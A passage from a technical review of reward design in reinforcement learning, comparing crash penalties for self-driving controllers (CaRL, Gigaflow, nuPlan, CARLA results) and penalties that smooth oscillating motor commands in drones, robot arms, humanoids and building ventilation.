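
| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre | How bad they were, who caused them and how difficult the roads were |
| Share of test runs with a collision | How long each run lasted |
| Time to collision: seconds until contact if both vehicles keep their speed and direction | Sudden braking or swerving |
| Departures from the road | What was beside the road, such as grass or a crowded pavement |
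| Red lights run | Whether anyone was crossing |
| Route completion: the share of the planned route that the car covers | How safely it drove, and whether it stranded its passengers |

California also requires companies to report disengagements, which happen when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. More cautious safety drivers take over earlier, which raises disengagements and lowers collisions, so Knox and colleagues suggest reading the two figures together.

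Average route completion can also be misleading. A car that always stops halfway has the same average as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, but most passengers would prefer the second car.

Combined scores are meant to balance safety against progress. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with every infraction. If each infraction multiplies the score by 0.65, a car that completes its route with two infractions scores 42 out of 100.

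Because the penalty factors multiply, the score depends heavily on the length of the test. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, simulated the score of a car that handles 84% of dangerous situations and loses 35% of its remaining score at each failure. The car averaged 0.6 out of 100 on a route with 90 such situations. It would average about 56 on a route with ten.

nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, takes a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, but gives zero for the whole scene if the car causes a collision. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, point out that such scores can contradict each other. Running a red light costs nearly as much as hitting another car in CARLA and nothing in nuPlan.

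### The indifference test

Knox and colleagues consider three outcomes: a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. They look for the success rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same average return.

Suppose success earns 100 points, a crash −50 and parking 0. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are worth the same when

100p − 50(1 − p) = 0

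which gives p = 1/3. At any higher success rate, driving earns more than parking, so this reward function tolerates almost two crashes in every three trips.

For a stricter limit, the crash penalty has to be much larger. If q is the highest acceptable share of trips with a crash, the penalty must be 100(1 − q)/q:

| Crashes accepted | Crash penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 trips | 100 |
| 1 in 10 trips | 900 |
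| 1 in 100 trips | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 99,900 |
| 1 in 829,000 trips | 82.9 million |

The last row corresponds roughly to human driving if each trip is 1 km long, since US drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. The penalty must be this large because it applies so rarely, just as the Minmax penalty grows when a controller has little influence over the outcome. The human crash rate depends on how a crash is defined and on the type of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also cite one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco.

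To compare reward functions with people, Knox and colleagues convert the break-even success rate into distance:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. With p = 1/3 and trips of 1 km, the result is one crash per kilometre.

### What published reward functions accept

Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. The one published with CARLA in 2017 gave one point per metre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimated that a successful 1 km trip earned 1,003 points, a crash halfway 501 and parking 0. The collision-damage penalty could subtract at most 0.00002 points.

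The other two reward functions scored parking above a guaranteed crash, but still scored driving above parking at very high crash rates. One, for crossing road junctions, scored driving and parking equally when the car crashed on about one trip in six, or every 0.11 km. The strictest, for driving through crowds, scored them equally at one crash per 1.02 km. It deducts about 2,300 points for a crash at walking pace, but it also deducts points at every time step. A car that stays parked until time runs out therefore loses 120 points, while a successful 40-metre trip loses only 31. Each successful trip scores 89 points more than parking, so 25 such trips make up for a crash.

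For comparison, Knox and colleagues used crash rates for US drivers aged 16–17 and 50–60, the age groups with the most and the fewest crashes per kilometre. They also estimated a rate for drunk 16–17-year-olds by multiplying the teenagers' rate by 37. The strictest reward function accepted a crash rate about 2,000 times that estimate.

These results rely on assumed trip lengths and speeds, and one of the nine tasks was a racing game, where crashes are harmless. Different assumptions would change the numbers but are unlikely to close a 2,000-fold gap.

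The penalties are probably low because a high penalty can stop the car from driving at all. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the controller behaved acceptably, so they would have rejected such a penalty.

### Why a larger penalty can leave the car parked

An untrained controller crashes often. If it crashes on half its trips and the penalty is 99,900 points, driving earns an average of −49,900 points and parking earns 0. Driving would score higher than parking only if the controller crashed on fewer than one trip in 1,000. The controller learns to stay parked, so it doesn't get the practice it needs to reach that rate.

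Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a controller that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that rises to its full value as driving improves. In the example, a car that crashes on one trip in ten still gains by driving if the penalty is below 900. The Lagrangian method does nearly the opposite, because it raises the penalty weight fastest when the controller is furthest over the limit.

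A small penalty can also keep a car parked if the reward does not include progress. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier controller whose reward had only penalties for collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, its best policy would have been to stay still. It learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers, and because the other cars in its training followed recorded paths and would hit a stationary car.

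Designers can also omit the crash penalty and just end the episode when the car crashes, as they sometimes do with walking robots when they fall. The car then loses the reward it would have received on the rest of the trip. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this so that a fast car won't stay too far from obstacles and the edge of the track.

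### Progress as the only source of reward

Jaeger and colleagues' controller, CaRL, earns reward only by advancing along its route:

reward at each step = progress × penalty factors − T

Progress is the percentage of the route covered in that step, so a whole trip is worth at most 100 points. Each penalty factor is 1 if the car obeys its rule and less than 1 if it doesn't. For example, if a speeding car covers 0.2% of the route in a step and the factor is 0.5, it earns 0.1 points. A collision or other serious infraction ends the episode. T is 1 if the episode ends in a collision or at a red light, and 0 otherwise.

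A crash halfway therefore earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, compared with 0 for parking. Any car that covers more than 1% of its route before crashing scores higher than a parked one, so CaRL's reward fails Knox and colleagues' test. This is intentional, as Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that an untrained car isn't punished for setting off.

However, the same crash loses 51 points compared with finishing the trip, so a capable controller has a strong incentive to avoid it. This incentive weakens along the route, and a crash at 95% loses only 6 points. In nuPlan, the simulation continues after the car has finished its route, and a crash at that stage would lose almost nothing, so Jaeger and colleagues added a small bonus for every step without a serious infraction.

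They compared this design with the reward from Roach, an earlier controller that earns points for matching a desired speed, position and heading. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a waiting car earns points without any risk. Some Roach controllers learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Most eventually stopped doing this but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

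Roach's reward also failed when Jaeger and colleagues increased the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps used for each network update, from 256 to 1,024. The driving score fell from 34 to 2, and on many routes the car didn't drive at all, since it could earn points for position and heading while standing still. With CaRL's reward, the same increase raised the score from 21 to 38. When each reward is used with its better mini-batch size, the scores differ by only 4 points, which is within the spread between training runs. The main advantage of CaRL's reward is that it works with large mini-batches, which make training on far more data practical. With 30 times as much data and a few other changes, the score reached 64.

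The final test used 36 simulated CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 staged dangerous situations:

| Controller | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle collisions per km | Pedestrian collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 64 | 82% | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Roach | 22 | 77% | 2.42 | 0.45 |
| Think2Drive (reinforcement learning) | 7 | 39% | 2.55 | 0.97 |
| PlanT (imitation) | 62 | 96% | 0.43 | 0.07 |
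| PDM-Lite (hand-written rules) | 73 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.00 |

CaRL was by far the safest of the three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but it still had a vehicle collision about every 2.8 km. This rate isn't comparable with human crash rates, because ordinary roads have far fewer dangerous situations and CARLA counts a collision against the controller even when another car hits it from behind. The controller with hand-written rules had half as many vehicle collisions as CaRL and completed every route. It had an unfair advantage, since it has advance information about which situation is coming, and it also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with CaRL's 16.4 km/h.

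CaRL scored 90.6 and completed 91.3% of the route on average in nuPlan's 1,118 scenes of everyday driving, with traffic that reacts to the car. It caused a collision in roughly 3% of these 15-second scenes. The best hand-written planner in the comparison scored 92.1 and caused collisions in about 2%.

### Self-play and adjustable penalties

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a controller by self-play, in which copies of one network control every car, cyclist and pedestrian and learn from all their experience. In their simulator, Gigaflow, the network drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days.

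The reward is a sum of many terms. Reaching a destination or a waypoint adds 1 point. A collision subtracts a weight plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second, so faster crashes get a larger penalty. The reward also includes smaller terms for lane position, comfort and speed, as well as penalties for leaving the road and running red lights.

The program randomly draws most of the weights for each road user in each episode, including a collision weight between 0 and 3. The network receives its own weights but not those of other road users, so it learns to drive among both reckless and cautious drivers. After training, engineers can make the network cautious by setting its collision weight to 3. Ramirez and colleagues' objection that every new weight requires a full training run therefore doesn't apply, although somebody still has to choose the weights.

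Even the cautious setting is lenient by the indifference test. At 10 m/s, the penalty for a crash is 3 + 1 = 4 points. On a trip with one destination and no waypoints, ignoring the smaller terms, driving has the same expected reward as staying parked if one trip in five ends in a crash. Yet the controller averaged 3 million km between incidents in Gigaflow.

A skilled driver gains very little by taking risks. Gigaflow discounts future reward by 0.1% per step of 0.3 seconds, so arriving 3 seconds earlier is worth about 0.01 points. A crash loses about 5 points, including the missed reward for reaching the destination. Saving those 3 seconds is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a crash. That would still be far too much risk for a human driver to take to save 3 seconds, but in the simulation the controller can usually avoid a crash by giving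 up even less reward.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also limited red lights in training to ten seconds. Discounting reduces the value of rewards that come after a long wait, so a controller might get a higher return by running the light. The short lights removed this incentive for controllers with a substantial red-light penalty. In tests, the trained controller still waited at much longer lights.

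As driving improves, dangerous moments become rare in the training data, a problem that Yang, Teh and colleagues identified in the hazard courses. Gigaflow therefore discards the roughly 80% of recorded steps from which the network has little left to learn and trains on the rest. Without this filter, performance on one CARLA test levelled off substantially lower.

The same network then drove in three other simulators without further training:

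| Test | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, older routes | 0.08 with vehicles and 0.02 with pedestrians per km | 99% of the route |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 15 in 1,118 scenes (1.3%) | Progress score of 93.6 out of 100 |
| Waymax, scenes of 8 seconds | 187 in 44,097 scenes (0.4%) | 107% of the distance that human drivers covered |

On the CARLA routes, the best hand-written controller had 0.20 vehicle collisions per km and completed 94% of the route. These routes have slower traffic than the ones in CaRL's test, so the two sets of CARLA results aren't comparable.

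Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the nuPlan and Waymax collisions and blamed their controller for only five of them, all in Waymax. Many scenes began with the car already touching someone, and in others a simulated driver swerved into it. These explanations are plausible, since the recorded human drivers also had a collision rate of 0.61% in Waymax. But the researchers were judging their own system, and good drivers avoid some crashes that others would have caused.

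The figure of 3 million km per incident is several times better than the US average for police-reported crashes, but it was measured in much easier conditions. Every other driver was a copy of the same network with the same cautious settings, and the network received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly rather than having to recognise them in camera images. The outside tests are too short to compare the network with human drivers. By the rule of three, showing a crash rate below one per 829,000 km takes about 2.5 million km without a crash, but all the Waymax scenes together amount to about 98 hours of driving.

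Jaeger and colleagues question the efficiency of this approach. A version of CaRL trained on a billion steps scored 93.1 on nuPlan, close to Gigaflow's 93.8 after a trillion steps, though total compute was similar because Gigaflow runs so fast. They also object to the Waymax test because it used the human driver's final position as a waypoint, which can reveal the correct lane.

### Newer reward designs and more varied training

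*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) gives a reward of up to 1 for progress without a collision and −1 for any trip with one. Staying parked therefore scores better than a certain crash, unlike under most of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined, but a controller that crashes on one trip in two can still score as well as one that stays parked. The controller starts by imitating human drivers, and a further penalty keeps it close to that behaviour, which should make it less likely to settle on staying parked.

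Other designs penalise danger before contact, as Marchesini and colleagues did for indoor robots. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds a penalty of 0.1 for each step in which the time to collision is below a threshold. *REAP* (2026), a system for automated parking, penalises driving too close to obstacles, because a car that learns only to avoid contact may still pass them with almost no margin. It also replaces the usual fixed crash penalty with one that depends on the crash's severity.

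In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is and becomes an obstacle for other cars. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which follows Gigaflow's reward design, ends a car's run after a collision with another vehicle only if the car's collision weight is at least 0.5. Cars with a lower weight lose points but drive on.

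The variety of training roads may matter more than the exact penalty. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often self-play controllers caused a collision in simulated test scenes with reactive traffic:

| Training maps | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% |

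Increasing the number of maps from 10 to 10,000 reduced the at-fault collision rate by more than 90%, after which it levelled off. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving lowered the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, but adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8%.

Human examples may also make controllers easier for people to predict. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that controllers trained only to maximise reward may drive in ways that people can't predict, and so fail to coordinate safely with them. Collision counts from self-play simulations can miss this problem, because the other drivers have all learned the same habits.

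## Oscillating motor commands: penalties for abrupt changes

A controller can reach its target without hitting anything and still damage the machine by reversing its motor commands many times a second. A penalty on abrupt changes usually reduces this oscillation sharply, and it is easier to apply than a penalty for crashes because the commands are the network's own output. In one simulated task, such a penalty cut a standard measure of oscillation by 91% while the return doubled, though performance seldom improves that much. Smoothing has little effect on performance when the oscillation served no purpose, but it can reduce performance considerably when the task needs sudden movements.

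### Why commands oscillate

The usual reward doesn't depend on how smoothly a controller acts, so nothing in training discourages oscillation. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy problem in which the controller moves a point to a goal. The controller observes the gap between the two, and the best command is the size of the gap. Common training algorithms instead produced controllers that nearly always commanded a large step in one direction or the other. If the gap is 0.1 and the controller always moves by 1, it overshoots by 0.9, moves back and repeats this forever. A controller that starts doing this early in training seems to keep doing it.

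Several algorithms also reward the network for varying its actions, so that it explores. Chen, Tang and colleagues argue in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) that this reward makes oscillation worse.

Abrupt switching can be the best strategy in a simulator. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) examines a controller that swings a pendulum upright and changes its command sharply at certain positions and speeds. This is optimal with perfect measurements, but near those positions and speeds a tiny sensor error produces a completely different command. A network with a limit on how fast its output can change with its input scored −157, slightly worse than an ordinary network's −153, but it kept the pendulum upright under deliberately harmful disturbances and the ordinary network didn't. Networks with a slightly tighter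 limit did not score as well.

Oscillation often gets worse when a controller moves from simulation to hardware. Neuroflight, a learned controller for small quadrotors, followed the pilot's commands well in simulation. On the real drone, its motor signal oscillated fast enough to overheat the motors, shorten the flight or make the drone unflyable. Only a few of the trained networks were fit to fly.

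Engineers routinely filter the signal in classical controllers. Mysore and colleagues tried this on a trained network in the toy problem. Two common filters caused overshoot and some oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. The network had trained without a filter, so adding one changed how the system responded. Training with the filter in place worked on some simple tasks, provided that the network also received its recent history, but it failed on the drone.

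### Three measures of smoothness

The action rate is the average squared change from one command to the next:

action rate = average of (a_t − a_{t−1})²

In mechanics, jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Applied to commands, it is the third difference:

jerk = a_t − 3a_{t−1} + 3a_{t−2} − a_{t−3}

Two short command sequences show how these measures differ:

| Commands | Action rate | Jerk |
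|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 4, then −4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0, then 0 |

Both sequences change by one unit per step, so they have the same action rate. Their jerk differs because the first switches the motor on and off at every step, while the second raises the power steadily.

Mysore and colleagues introduced a third measure, the smoothness score, which has become the standard in this field. It uses a Fourier transform to break the command signal down into frequencies, then weights each frequency by its amplitude:

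score = 2/(n·f_s) × sum of (M_i × f_i)

M_i is the amplitude of component i, f_i is its frequency, n is the number of components and f_s is the number of commands per second. An oscillation at 20 Hz counts ten times as much as one of the same amplitude at 2 Hz. Despite the name, a lower score means smoother commands.

Scores from different tasks or papers aren't comparable. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO scored 0.006 in Mysore and colleagues' tests and 1.46 in a later study, evidently on a different scale. *POISE* (2026), which presents a newer smoothing method, uses a formula that leaves out the highest frequency. Taken literally, the formula would give a perfect score of zero to a long signal that alternated exactly at every step. Real signals are rarely that regular, so this probably matters little in practice.

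### A penalty in the reward or in the training loss

The simplest penalty subtracts abrupt changes from the reward, like the penalties in the earlier cases:

new reward = r − w·‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

The double bars mean that the squared changes are added up over all motors. The alternative is to add the penalty to the training loss, the quantity that the training algorithm minimises when it updates the network:

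new loss = ordinary loss + λ·‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖²

Here π(s_t) is the network's command in the current state and π(s_{t+1}) its command in the next one.

When the penalty is part of the reward, the controller has to learn by trial and error that abrupt commands lower the return. Adding the penalty to the loss instead lets the algorithm calculate how each network weight affects the difference between the two commands and adjust the weights accordingly. The reward stays the same, so returns from runs with different penalty weights remain comparable. A collision penalty can't normally be added to the loss in this way, because a crash also depends on the surroundings and the algorithm has no formula that connects it to the network's weights.

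Penalties in the reward can also backfire. Chen and Tang's group subtracted 0.05 points whenever a simulated car changed its action. This reduced oscillation on a two-way road but was counterproductive at an intersection, where the ordinary reward is sparse. They suspect, but didn't test, that the penalty distorted the reward enough for the controller to settle on a poor strategy. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites two further reports that such penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

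The size of the penalty matters too. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) tested weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on simulated figures that imitate recorded movements. The largest weight slowed learning but improved imitation, except for the backflip, which the controller failed to learn.

### CAPS on a real quadrotor

Mysore and colleagues' method, conditioning for action policy smoothness (CAPS), adds two terms to the training loss. The temporal term penalizes differences between the network's commands in consecutive states, which discourages changes over time. The spatial term penalizes differences between its commands in the actual state and in a copy of that state with random noise added, about as large as the expected sensor error. This makes the network less sensitive to errors in its inputs.

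In tests on four simulated tasks with four training algorithms, CAPS lowered the smoothness score in all 16 combinations (a lower score means smoother control). The average return fell in nine combinations and rose in seven. The clearest losses were on the pendulum, which the smoother controllers took longer to bring upright.

The test flights used a real quadrotor:

| Controller | Current (amps) | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Smoothness score (× 1,000) |
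|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight | 22.87 | 5.19 | 4.3 |
| Classical (PID) | 8.07 | 5.01 | 0.4 |
| PPO with temporal term | 7.59 | 7.82 | 1.10 |
| PPO with spatial term | 4.59 | 14.85 | 0.37 |
| PPO with both terms (CAPS) | 4.86 | 9.28 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, which Mysore and colleagues describe as an almost 80% cut in power consumption. Its tracking error was 79% higher, which they still consider acceptable for flight. Using only the spatial term reduced current slightly more, but the tracking error was nearly three times Neuroflight's.

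The classical controller drew 65% less current than Neuroflight, so much of the 80% saving reflects how wasteful Neuroflight was. The classical controller also had the smallest error of all. The penalty is not the only difference between Neuroflight and CAPS, because Neuroflight trained on an elaborate reward and CAPS on a simple one. However, the Neuroflight row shows the best network its developers had, while the CAPS row is an average over ten networks, all of them fit to fly. Engineers may value that reliability more than the exact saving.

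### Allowing steady changes

The temporal term in CAPS has the same blind spot as the action rate, because it penalises a steady change as heavily as a zigzag. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore penalise the change in the change:

(a_{t+1} − a_t) − (a_t − a_{t−1})

In the table of short sequences, this has a size of 2 for the zigzag and 0 for the steady rise. Their method, Grad-CAPS, also divides the result by the net movement over the two steps. A change of +15 followed by −10 gives 25/5 = 5, while +10 followed by +15 gives 5/25 = 0.2. A zigzag with little or no net movement therefore gets a heavy penalty, whether its swings are large or small.

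The difference matters for fast movements. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, soft actor-critic (SAC), another common training algorithm, earned a return of 13,060. CAPS lowered this by 22% to 10,126, while Grad-CAPS kept it at 13,092. But the average change in command fell by 39% with CAPS and by only 10% with Grad-CAPS, so Grad-CAPS kept the return partly by smoothing less. CAPS also has an advantage on this measure because it minimises almost exactly that quantity. On a simulated humanoid, Grad-CAPS improved both measures, with a 34% smaller change in command and a return of 8,014 instead of 7,530.

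*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) introduces ASAP, which combines the Grad-CAPS term with a new spatial term. The noisy copies of states used in CAPS may never occur, so ASAP uses only recorded states. A second output of the network predicts each command from the previous state, and the penalty is the difference between this prediction and the actual command. If small disturbances can lead from one state to several slightly different ones, the prediction settles near the average of the commands in those states, and the penalty pulls each command towards that average.

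ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43% with PPO and 28% with SAC, over six tasks each. With PPO, the largest reduction was 90% on the hopping robot, whose average return fell by 7%, well within the spread between results. In a more realistic simulator, ASAP reduced a robot arm's average error in reaching its targets from 0.90 cm to 0.62 cm. On a task in which the arm lifts a cube, the smoothness score fell by 60% and the average return barely changed, but the returns varied about twice as much. Kwak and Hwang think the penalty restricted exploration, so that some runs never learned the task properly.

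### CATS: one penalty that grows during training

Ahn and colleagues drop the spatial term altogether. Their method is called conditioning for action using only temporal smoothness (CATS), and its penalty weight rises in a straight line from zero:

weight after k of K training steps = (k/K)·λ

The controller first learns to do the task and then to do it smoothly. Knox and colleagues suggest, for similar reasons, that crash penalties should start small and grow as driving improves.

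Ahn and colleagues prove that a temporal penalty acts indirectly against sensor noise. Earlier researchers had assumed that it did not, since it only compares successive states. When two different states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls the command in each towards the command in that next state, and therefore towards each other. For example, suppose the two states are equally likely and have commands of 0.4 and 0.7, and the command in the next state is 0.5. The average temporal penalty is (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.025. If we pick twice at random from the two earlier states, the commands differ by 0.3 half the time and by 0 otherwise, so the average squared difference is 0.045. By the theorem, this can never be more than twice the average temporal penalty, or 0.05 in this example.

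The proof covers only states that share a next state. CATS reduces sensitivity to noise if nearby states tend to lead to the same next state, which is plausible for a robot that moves smoothly but isn't guaranteed. In the experiments, CATS usually made the network about as insensitive to noise as several methods with an explicit spatial term did, except with SAC on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

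These are the results without noise, over ten training runs. Each cell gives return, then smoothness score:

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | ASAP | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1,411 / 1.464 | 2,807 / 1.111 | 2,973 / 0.127 |
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 / 1.162 | 2,780 / 0.441 | 3,002 / 0.222 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 / 1.682 | 3,754 / 0.490 | 4,071 / 0.407 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 221 / 0.209 | 191 / 0.213 | 227 / 0.194 |
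| Pendulum, PPO | −218 / 0.469 | −223 / 0.449 | −184 / 0.343 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,656 / 2.286 | 3,588 / 1.383 | 4,251 / 0.557 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 / 1.507 | 3,014 / 0.655 | 3,046 / 0.259 |
| Walker, SAC | 4,189 / 1.268 | 4,466 / 0.795 | 4,714 / 0.419 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 276 / 0.424 | 276 / 0.248 | 278 / 0.196 |
| Pendulum, SAC | −149 / 0.984 | −148 / 0.485 | −149 / 0.291 |

CATS lowered the smoothness score by an average of 63% and never lowered the average return. Most of the increases in return are uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap with those of the unpenalised controllers. The clear exception is PPO on Ant, where the return more than doubled and the score fell by 91%. PPO had done poorly on Ant without a penalty, so it had a lot of room to improve. CATS helped very little with PPO on LunarLander, where the commands were already fairly smooth and the score fell by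 only 7%.

The comparison with ASAP isn't quite even. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS for these tests but took ASAP's settings from its original publication, although Kwak and Hwang worked on both methods. With PPO on Hopper, ASAP scored 0.441 and CATS scored 0.222 in these tests, but ASAP scored 0.179 in Kwak and Hwang's own tests. The two studies used different PPO settings, so we can't rank the methods by these scores, but they suggest that tuning explains part of CATS's lead. However, CATS has only one setting to tune, and it added about 20% to training time, less than any other method in the comparison.

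Increasing the weight gradually helped on some tasks but not on others. With PPO on Ant, a constant weight of λ gave the same return as CATS and a slightly lower score, so the gradual increase did not account for that result. With SAC on Ant, the constant weight gave a smoother controller than CATS, with a score of 0.290, but the return fell to 2,572, 30% below that of the unpenalised controller and 39% below that of CATS. A strong penalty from the start apparently kept the robot from finding its best way of walking.

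### Noisy sensors and a real robot arm

Ahn and colleagues then added random errors to the sensor readings of the Hopper and Walker controllers. At every noise level, CATS had a higher return and a lower smoothness score than the same algorithm without a penalty. But noise still degraded the controllers trained with CATS. When the errors were half as large as each reading's normal variation, the return of PPO with CATS on Hopper fell from 3,002 to 1,743, compared with a fall from 2,658 to 1,343 without the penalty. The smoothness score of SAC with CATS on the same task rose from 0.259 to 1.429, nearly as high as that of the unpenalised controller without noise.

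An explicit spatial term may still help when the sensors are noisy. With PPO on Walker, CAPS produced slightly smoother commands than CATS at the higher noise levels and had a similar return.

They also ran controllers on a real robot arm. In the first task, the arm had to stay close to a target for one second, and in the second it had to place a cube:

| Result on the real arm | PPO alone | CAPS | CATS |
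|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed within 10 cm of the target | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Stayed within 5 cm of the target | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Placed the cube correctly | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

In simulation, all three controllers had stayed within 10 cm every time. On the real arm, the controller without a penalty oscillated too much to hold its position, and smoothing clearly helped. Smoothing made no clear difference to the cube task, in which the arm only has to reach the target and let go, and ten attempts are too few to rank the methods.

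Even CATS, which met the 5 cm target every time in simulation, met it in only one of six cases on hardware, so smooth commands solve only part of the problem of moving to hardware. Each result also comes from a single network. Ahn and colleagues left out the reward penalties that engineers often use, so PPO alone is a weak baseline.

### What smoothness costs a humanoid

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-WBC*, measured the cost of smoothness on a simulated version of an 80 kg humanoid robot that imitates recorded human movements. An attempt succeeds if the robot's height, heading and body parts stay within fixed distances of the recording throughout. The standard reward contained penalties for abrupt commands and for effort, such as high torque. They removed both kinds of penalty, then tried adding CAPS or Grad-CAPS to the training loss instead:

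| Smoothness penalty | Success, ordinary movements | Success, hard movements | Action rate | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| None | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 | 2.01 |
| CAPS in the loss | 98.75% | 93.30% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAPS in the loss | 98.95% | 93.39% | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Without the penalties, the failure rate on hard movements fell from 8.2% to 4.7%, but the action rate nearly tripled. Some of the extra change in the commands may have been useful for fast movements, but much of it was jitter. The share of the command signal's power between 8 and 25 Hz rose from 0.9% to 6.3%. Jiang and colleagues consider this controller unfit for a real robot.

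Grad-CAPS brought the action rate almost back to its original level and kept about half of the improvement in success. This is good evidence that where the penalty is applied matters as well as its size. However, Jiang and colleagues also removed the effort penalties and didn't test that change separately, so some of the improvement may have come from letting the robot use more force.

Some of the robot's movements also included a slow sway, which neither CAPS nor Grad-CAPS removed, even with a larger weight. A slow sway changes the command very little from one step to the next, so it barely increases either the penalties or the action rate.

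*POISE* reduces oscillation without any penalty on the controller itself. Algorithms such as SAC train a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of each possible command, and the controller learns to pick the command with the highest estimate. If the peak of these estimates jumps about from one state to the next, so do the commands. *POISE* penalises movement of the peak in proportion to the value that the controller would lose by keeping its old command. For a single motor, this loss is approximately

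u²/(2B)

where u is the change in the slope of the estimates at the old command and B is the sharpness of the peak. The peak itself moves by about u/B. With u = 0.2, a flat peak with B = 1 moves by 0.2 and a sharp one with B = 10 by only 0.02, so the flat one gets ten times the penalty.

The smoothness score was on average 5.9 times lower over six tasks, compared with 2.2 times lower for the best of the other methods. Return rose by 14% on Ant, fell by 11% on Hopper and showed no clear change on the other four tasks.

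### Fewer equipment switches in buildings

Erratic commands are also a problem for heating and ventilation equipment, because frequent starts use extra power and wear out the parts. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested three penalties in the reward, based on the first, second and third differences between commands, the third being a penalty on jerk. The network also received its last three commands as inputs, because the penalty couldn't be predicted without them.

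They began with simulated robots, using PPO and five runs per method. The jerk penalty always produced the lowest jerk, but it was expensive for the robots that have to run or hop:

| Penalty | HalfCheetah: return / jerk | Hopper: return / jerk | LunarLander: return / jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,052 / 6.81 | 1,977 / 8.01 | 204 / 2.52 |
| First difference | 990 / 2.81 | 1,711 / 2.57 | 102 / 2.22 |
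| Second difference | 937 / 1.73 | 1,577 / 2.83 | 185 / 1.50 |
| Third difference (jerk) | 725 / 1.44 | 1,379 / 1.82 | 230 / 1.05 |

The jerk penalty reduced return on HalfCheetah by 31%, although Ahmed and colleagues call the penalty's effect on return modest. Many engineers would prefer the first-difference penalty, which removed most of the jerk on that task and reduced return by only 6%. The jerk penalty did not reduce return on the spacecraft task, although returns there varied widely between runs.

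The comparison also favours the jerk penalty in two ways. Ahmed and colleagues measure smoothness by jerk, the same quantity that this penalty reduces. They also gave all three penalties a weight of 0.1, which doesn't make them equally strong. For the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, the squared first difference is 1, the second is 4 and the third is 16, so the jerk penalty is 16 times as large as the first-difference penalty. A more heavily weighted first-difference penalty might have worked just as well.

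They then tested the method on a simulated two-zone building based on data from a real building. The controller set the target temperatures and the positions of the air dampers, and its reward combined energy use with comfort. The jerk penalty cut the number of equipment switches by 60%, and they describe the reward as competitive.

Ahmed and colleagues don't report energy use, so we don't know how much energy this saved. They argue for a saving by citing other research, including an energy reduction of about 10% from a different control method. They don't report room temperatures either, so the occupants may have been as comfortable as before or somewhat less comfortable. A combined reward can't show which, because lower energy use can offset a room that is too cold.

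## Heating and ventilation: a penalty or a constraint

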